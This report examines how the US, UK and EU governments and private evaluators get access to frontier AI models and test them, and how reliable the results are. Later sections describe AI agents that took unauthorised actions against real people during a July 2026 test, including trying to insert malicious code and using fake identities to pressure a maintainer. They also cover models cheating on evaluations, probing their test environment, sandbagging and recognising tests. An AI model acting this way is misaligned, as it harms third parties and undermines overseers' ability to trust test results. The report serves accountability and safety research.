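Even so, the decision was convenient for ECMWF. The public lost the charts that showed four company models beside ECMWF's own, and the replacements ECMWF recommends all come from public agencies. Readers of its charts can no longer see whether Google's newest global model beats AIFS. Google found in its own comparison that its model does, but ECMWF could repeat that test only with forecasts Google supplies.

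ECMWF also produces the data that others treat as the truth when judging forecasts, and the choice between ERA5 and its operational analysis can reverse a ranking of models. ECMWF staff therefore have reason to also check forecasts against weather stations, as they did for Pangu-Weather and in the 2026 test. Station readings come from many countries, and a weather service that distrusts ECMWF's evaluation of a model can check it against readings from its own stations.

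## What access and resources do governments have for testing frontier AI models?

To test a frontier AI model, governments need the model itself or at least a connection to it. They have no independent records against which to check someone else's evaluation, as a weather service does with its own temperature readings. In the US and the UK, the company that built the model decides whether to grant access, while in the European Union the authorities have a legal right to demand it.

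| Tester | Basis of access | What the tester can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary agreements | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | White House officials reportedly halted its public reports in June 2026 |
| National Security Agency and other agencies (US) | Voluntary framework | Models with strong hacking abilities, for up to 30 days before selected partners get them | The government, which classifies the benchmark |
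| AISI (UK) | Voluntary agreements | Models, some of them before release, and some companies' systems for monitoring their own AI | AISI, which publishes many results |
| AI Office (EU) | Law | A query interface and, if necessary, source code | The European Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| METR, a non-profit, at Anthropic | The company's consent | Internal company data | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |

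### Agreements with American companies

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was later called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not cover other frontier developers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

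On 5 May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That number is hard to interpret because NIST doesn't list the models or how long each evaluation took, and one model could account for several evaluations.

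NIST says developers frequently give the government versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and this is probably the most valuable thing they provide. A released model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a tester can't tell from the refusal whether the model could have helped. Criminals may find a way around the refusal, so the government needs to know what the model could do without safeguards. Testers who have only the public product must break the safeguards first, and may fail where a more patient attacker would succeed.

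NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether testers hold the model weights, how many days they get with a model, or whether a developer can object to publication. Staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

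A company could decline to renew its agreement, which is voluntary, and an administration could drop the programme because Congress has not written the centre's duties into law. Neither the companies nor other parts of the government are legally required to act on the test results.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models concerns their "advanced cyber capabilities", in practice how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), were to build a classified benchmark for these capabilities and set a threshold on it.

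A developer can then ask whether a model in development is above the threshold. If it is, the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners can include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not require a licence or permit.

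The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release that news reports often use as the reference point. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

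A hacking benchmark will also miss other dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking. CAISI does look at biological and chemical risks, but NIST describes the centre's job as leading *unclassified* evaluations. The US therefore has a small civilian centre with a broad remit and a more powerful security process with a narrow one. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

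The order gives the final say to the director of the NSA, after consultation with the National Cyber Director and others, but is a little unclear about what this covers. The agencies together are to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake and that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

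NHC also writes the rules for scoring hurricane models and does the scoring itself. This works because anyone can read the rules and repeat the calculations, which is impossible with a classified benchmark.

The NSA also has a stake in the models it assesses. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use a model while assessing how dangerous it is, and to stay on good terms with its developer. NOAA is in a similar position with Google.

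The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details of the most capable models, their computers become a more attractive target for spies.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

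American officials have stronger tools than the testing agreements suggest. In June 2026 the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before they became available again. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model the same month.

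A company has no legal duty to hand over its next model for government testing, but refusing could be expensive.

This leverage might make up for the weakness of the agreements if test results guided its use, but they seem not to have done so in Anthropic's case. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the centre played little part.

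The administration had separately designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

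A government tester can face pressure from its own government as well as from developers and suppliers. The government may want a harsh verdict on a company it dislikes or a mild one on a company it favours. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result under such pressure, but outsiders could hardly detect it if the results stay private.

### Why the public reports stopped

Amrith Ramkumar first reported that CAISI had to stop publishing in The Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026, a week after the order (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited in Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). According to Gizmodo's account of the story, which relied on unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The centre was to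 keep testing and share its results inside the government.

The reported reason was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that implementing the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". The security concern is reasonable up to a point, since a detailed report on what a model can break into would also help criminals. But in April AISI, the agency of a close American ally, had published its own evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version. It evidently thought it could tell the public something useful without helping attackers much.

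The pause was also incomplete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai because GLM-5.2's weights are public. In July the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Two cases are too few to establish a policy, but they are consistent with the government publishing its findings about Chinese models and withholding those about American ones.

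On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised the centre's work on Chinese models and asked the White House to let it publish again "to the extent possible". In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies themselves. The centre had still not resumed publishing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

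### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which sets the detailed rules for access. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials discussed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Three people familiar with the talks said only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House declined to comment. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

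The government gave its reasons only after a lawsuit. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation, asked for the framework and related documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued. In September it narrowed its request by agreement with the government. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. The AI news site Bot Mutiny sets out the refusal in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026):

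| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential customer lists |

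Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these grounds hold.

This argument is strongest for the benchmark itself. If developers could see the test questions, they could train their models on them and inflate their scores. It is harder to see why all seven pages of rules for a voluntary programme have to be secret. A public version could state how long testers usually get, who settles disputes and what makes a company eligible as a partner, without revealing anything about how to attack a computer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling".

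The 28 messages on the list of withheld records are dated from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing partners for early access five weeks before the date on the framework. The list doesn't identify the companies or models.

### Who CAISSI answers to

CAISI has had unstable leadership throughout this period. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according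 to the report.

In November the Associated Press reported a less formal version of the same change. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect people still working at CAISI, said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the centre's findings might now be softened to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

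Both could be right. Transformer's account of the Anthropic episode suggests that the centre had too little influence when it was further away. But an informal reporting line is a poor way to gain influence, because it leaves no record of who asked for a change to a finding. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISI, and instead pointed to Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

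In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will check that they do. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards.

### The UK: more money, the same dependence on consent

AISI has no regulatory powers, so it too depends on developers' goodwill. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, on the same day as CAISI's new agreements.

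These arrangements allow more than asking a finished product questions. AISI tested an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would act against its users' intentions. It has also attacked the monitoring systems that some companies use to watch their AI agents, so it can examine part of a company's defences as well as the model. But no law guarantees it a minimum number of days with a model, and a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

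AISI has a much larger budget than CAISSI. Congress gives CAISSI $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million government loan that CAISSI is spreading over two years, which brings CAISSI's 2026 total to about $15 million. It finds that AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI has somewhere between $80 million and $90 million a year.

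Neither figure is large by the standards of weather forecasting. The contract for NOAA's current supercomputers averages about $63 million a year, more than four times CAISI's whole budget, including the loan.

AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its budget, so it has more money per person, which it needs for computing. An AI agent attempting a long task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, may take thousands of steps, and the tester pays for each one. AISI's experiments found that agents showed greater abilities when they were allowed to use more computing. An agency that stops its tests early to save money may therefore conclude that a model can't do something it could have done with more computing. AISI has built a free tool that stops tests once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing where results are still uncertain.

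Money probably isn't the only reason AISI is better known. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents published with their mid-2026 models, credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISSI with none. CAISSI may have found less, but it is equally possible that its findings stayed inside the government, as the White House had asked. Transformer rates CAISSI's small team among the strongest technical groups in Washington. The team includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

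AISI has also published results that reflect badly on developers. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It disclosed a serious incident in its own testing too, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. Since AISI disclosed its own failure, it probably isn't hiding developers' failures, but outsiders can't see what it left out or whether developers read drafts.

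AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and the interim director appointed in 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. So close links to the head of government don't by themselves stop a testing body from publishing. The difference so far is that American officials reportedly told their testing body to stop publishing.

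Smaller countries can borrow some of this capacity. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and has agreements to work with institutes or governments in Australia, Germany and the US. A government that uses the free software still needs access to the models, and companies have less reason to grant it to a country with a small market and no AI industry.

### The EU: a legal right to look

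The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the European Commission a power that CAISI and AISI lack. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require the developer to provide access through a query interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 doesn't mention model weights, but its wording may be broad enough to cover them.

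The office can use this power only if the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether it is complying with the Act, or if the office is investigating a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Its request must state the legal basis and the reasons, and set a deadline for the company to provide access.

A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to build an enforcement record. The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce requests for access, so an evaluation could be under way without the public knowing.

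The European power also applies later in a model's life than the voluntary access in the US and the UK. The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the office probably can't demand to see a finished model that a company hasn't released or uses only internally. CAISI, by contrast, has already tested unreleased models with companies' agreement. The weeks before release are the most useful time to test a model that people might misuse to attack hospitals or power stations.

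A legal right to access has a clear advantage because it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. If AISI publishes something that angers a developer, it risks losing access to the next model. The AI Office could publish the same thing and still demand access to the next model, though it must protect trade secrets and source code. The law doesn't guarantee that the Office has enough skilled testers to use that access well.

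### What a non-profit saw at Anthropic

Companies also let private evaluators test their models. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this work, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was given access to Anthropic's internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its conclusions that November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Questioning a finished model could not have provided the evidence, which was in the company's records of how its work had changed.

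But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern may well be justified. METR made clear how important the redacted material was, so readers know roughly how much they are missing, but they still can't check its reasoning. If METR misread a chart or gave one unusual month too much weight, nobody outside the two organisations could find the mistake.

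NHC saw far less of Google's model than METR saw of Anthropic's internal data, yet outsiders can check far more of NHC's conclusions. Outsiders would also struggle to check the findings of a government tester with METR's level of access, unless the tester had the right to publish its evidence or at least show it to a second team that the company had not chosen.

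## What have government tests of frontier AI models found, and how reliable are they?

AISI and CAISI mostly use their access to a model for capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do. Testers can't check the results against real catastrophes, so readers have to judge their reliability by the test methods.

### From a danger to a score

To find out whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network, government testers first work out the steps an attacker would take, from gaining access to one machine to reaching the data worth stealing, and which of those steps stop most attackers today. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling. It has found that models' performance varies greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score on one kind is poor evidence about the others.

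The testers then write tasks for each ability on the route. AISI has 96 short cyber tasks, which cover skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking encryption. It uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026). Of these, 18 are within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. AISI often uses a "capture the flag" format, in which testers hide a short piece of text in a computer system and the model succeeds if it finds the text. Longer tasks take place on a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish.

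A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to software called a *scaffold*, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output so the model can continue. Testers also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. On AISI's short tasks, a model gets five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, and on a range it gets ten runs of up to 100 million each.

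The average success rate over those attempts understates what an attacker who can keep trying could do. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵).

A computer can check whether a model found a flag, but laboratory instructions are harder to mark, so AISI uses other language models to score them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means that something essential is missing. AISI compares the automatic scores with those of human experts, and it has tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check that a good score means a workable experiment.

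A model's score is hard to interpret without comparing it with experts' scores. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A model that scores 60% on either set has done better than the experts, though 60% would be a mediocre mark in most exams.

An *uplift study* tests how much an AI model helps people by comparing a group that uses the model with a group that has only the internet. In AISI's study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the model group a success rate of 54%, with an interval of 41% to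 66%. The effect is large, but it is on written instructions, which a person still has to carry out.

### What AISI's tests found

The Trends Report draws on AISI's tests of more than 30 models from 2022 to October 2025. These are some of its main results:

| Ability | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved in late 2023 | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | Over 40% solved |
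| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than experts in 2022 | Up to 60% better than experts |
| Advice on failed laboratory experiments | First model to beat experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% better than experts |
| Simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |

The percentages for biology are relative to the experts' scores. Models that did "60% better" than the experts' 38% earned about 61% of the available marks, so they still missed more than a third.

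In AISI's internal studies, novices using a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this could be because more motivated participants used it more. However, models could find the genetic sequences needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often put them together in the wrong order.

The cyber results soon became outdated. On one range in the 2025 report, models rarely got past the easiest of the first three flags. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and by July four publicly released closed models had completed a different 32-step range. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish was doubling about every eight months, but it later found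 that the doubling had sped up, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

Outsiders can follow the trends UK AISI reports but can't recompute them. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and its Frontier AI Trends Report avoids ranking particular models or developers. Before publishing the report, AISI had mostly shared its findings inside government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

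### Kimi K3 against the American models

The UK and US governments did name models in their joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI (the US centre's old name) published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which is running code of its choice on the target machine. The strongest closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of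 the 41 flaws.

They also ran it on "The Last Ones", the 32-step range, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Runs completed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |

One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the steps reached are better evidence of the gap than the completed runs. The single success still shows that the model can attack a small, badly defended network on its own once somebody gives it a way in. However, the range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders included a working attack path, which a real network may not have.

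Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores use more benchmarks. The testers say the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public, and Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

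The comparison also needs care because the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more out of Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

AISI's wider comparison that month put two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

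AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer ranges. When a model stops partway through a range, the testers also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

### Questions the model may have seen

Weather models can score misleadingly well on years they trained on, and language models can do the same on benchmark questions. The problem is harder to rule out for language models because they train on enormous amounts of internet text, where people post and discuss benchmark questions, and outsiders rarely know what the training data included.

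The US centre's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is the most useful published example. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The centre had chosen its nine benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them used questions that were not public.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
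|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Never published | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by a few outsiders at most | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Drawn from a university's training site | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |

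The table is consistent with DeepSeek having trained on the public questions, but doesn't establish that it did. The public science and mathematics tests are so easy for current models that none can fall far behind on them, and the widest gap is on hacking tasks, even though those came from an existing site. DeepSeek may also have chosen to report the benchmarks where its model did well. Any of these explanations would make the developer's figures a poor guide, which is a good reason for an outsider to pick the tests.

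To turn nine results into one number, the centre used a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the full table of successes and failures, giving equal weight to each of the five fields it tested and to each benchmark within a field. It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about one time in 15.

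The formula assumes that a model is equally strong or weak at everything, and the table shows otherwise. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level on mathematics and far behind on hacking. How many months it trails depends heavily on what the tester measures:

| Tester | Tests | How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
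| AISI | The 32-step range | More than 7 months |
| CAISSI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself from the published weights. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain CAISI's lower scores. Its earlier test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, had a similar outcome. CAISI rated it the best Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models and only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

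Another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme based on unseen data, on 24 July 2026. Data owners give NIST a task and a dataset that nobody else has seen, developers volunteer their models, and NIST itself scores every model on the same data. It publishes the scores by model name, with a measure of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

NIST's testbed programme is still tiny. It started with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes the first three, which involve interpreting images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on these tasks may not resemble its results on new ones. The tests measure whether a model is useful for a particular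 job, so they provide little evidence about hacking or weapons capabilities, but the same method could be used to test those.

Scale AI built the chemistry benchmark DualChem with CAISSI under a joint research agreement from February 2025, and published the results in October 2026. Most of its 600 questions were written by chemists with advanced degrees, and the answers could help either an honest researcher or a poisoner. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% correct, and the best reached about 67%. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but usually answered it anyway.

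Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help. They already knew chemistry, so this gain doesn't measure what a novice could do. With help they did about as well as the average model does alone, which suggests they may mostly have passed on the model's answers.

According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, and CAISSI and other government experts advised on its scope and question types. Scale evaluated the models and published the findings. It has a commercial interest because it builds testing systems for private companies as well as governments, although the results show no obvious favouritism. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely circulated tests, so the questions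 had to be new to them.

Even a secret test becomes less useful as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in existing dangerous-biology benchmarks no longer tell models apart. Recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks, which experts think bear on real risks. A benchmark-wide average would hide much of that improvement because models had already solved the easy questions.

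### How hard the testers tried

A model scores higher if it has seen the test questions in advance and lower if the testers put in too little effort. When the ability being tested is dangerous, underestimating it is the worse mistake.

A model's test results depend partly on how much effort the testers put in. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, with better instructions and tools, without changing the model itself. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it is unknown how much another week of work would have added. The model also needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

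Safeguards cause a similar problem when testers have to get past them first. AISI has found a general way round the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the work involved varies widely. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known trick for one model, while another model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method. This source of error mostly disappears when developers switch the safeguards off for testers.

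Extra effort can also inflate a score if testers tune the scaffold on the same tasks they later use for the result. The AI Security Institute follows standard machine learning practice and uses separate tasks for tuning and testing. Uneven effort between models is harder to correct. In its comparison of open and closed models, the Institute did no special tuning for the open ones and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The true gap may therefore be a little shorter than the four to seven months it estimated.

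### The July 2026 test that reached real people

To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, AISI gave its test agents open internet access and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of those agents acted against people and organisations outside the test.

UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

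On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down the runs within an hour. The activity had already gone on for up to three days. Staff detected it through general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching evaluations as they ran.

The agents were trying to complete the task, as far as AISI can tell. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or forbidden it. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

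Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, which left public messages and accounts that agents in other runs found and used. Because the runs were not independent, they provide less evidence than 43 separate trials would. This could also distort ordinary test scores if one agent solves a task using what another left behind.

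AISI says it should have reconsidered open internet access as models improved. Its staff must now justify access for each evaluation, and it is building finer controls over what an agent can reach and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also checking more carefully that the intended route to a solution works, and reviewing older evaluations for similar behaviour. It asked METR to review the incident independently. In October it published an update on the new security measures and the work still to do.

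A model tested without internet access may do worse than an attacker's model would, because attackers download tools and look things up. AISI hopes to keep its ranges realistic while limiting where the agents can go, but a more contained test will probably measure a little less of what a model can do.

The incident also casts doubt on passing results. A week before it, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model gets the flag by a shortcut the testers didn't intend, the scoring software records a success even though the model never showed the skill being tested. Testers can catch this by reading the record of what the model did, but a single long run may contain thousands of steps. AISI has released software to help people search these records.

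### Models that recognise a test

AISI can't be certain when the agents in the July test understood they were dealing with real people. That uncertainty affects other results, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

A test environment contains clues about who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed-off part of its research system and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

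A test of ability can be misleading if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, and other research has found that they can deliberately fail dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. As of December 2025, AISI had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted in a test.

How reassuring that is depends on how well the detection methods work. AISI tried one kind that reads what the model writes and another that looks for signs of deception in its internal activity. On small models, the internal method worked on both easy and hard tasks, while the other got worse as tasks got harder. Both did worse on a larger model with a more complex job, possibly because honest mistakes on hard tasks look much like deliberate ones. The internal method also requires access to the model's internals, which a government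 tester may not have.

Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable to deception, since a model need only act well while it is being watched. In the July incident, agents may instead have behaved worse because they took real people for characters in an exercise. When UK AISI published the incident report, it described its evidence on this as mixed and was still analysing it. If the agents did think the people were fictional, the test is weaker evidence of how they would treat people they knew to be real.

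### Weeks, or less

Testing before release has to fit the developer's timetable. The AI Security Institute described three levels of testing in 2024. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests, in which staff try to draw out the model's abilities and experts look for weaknesses, take another one to two weeks. The deepest tests can include studies with human volunteers and take several weeks more.

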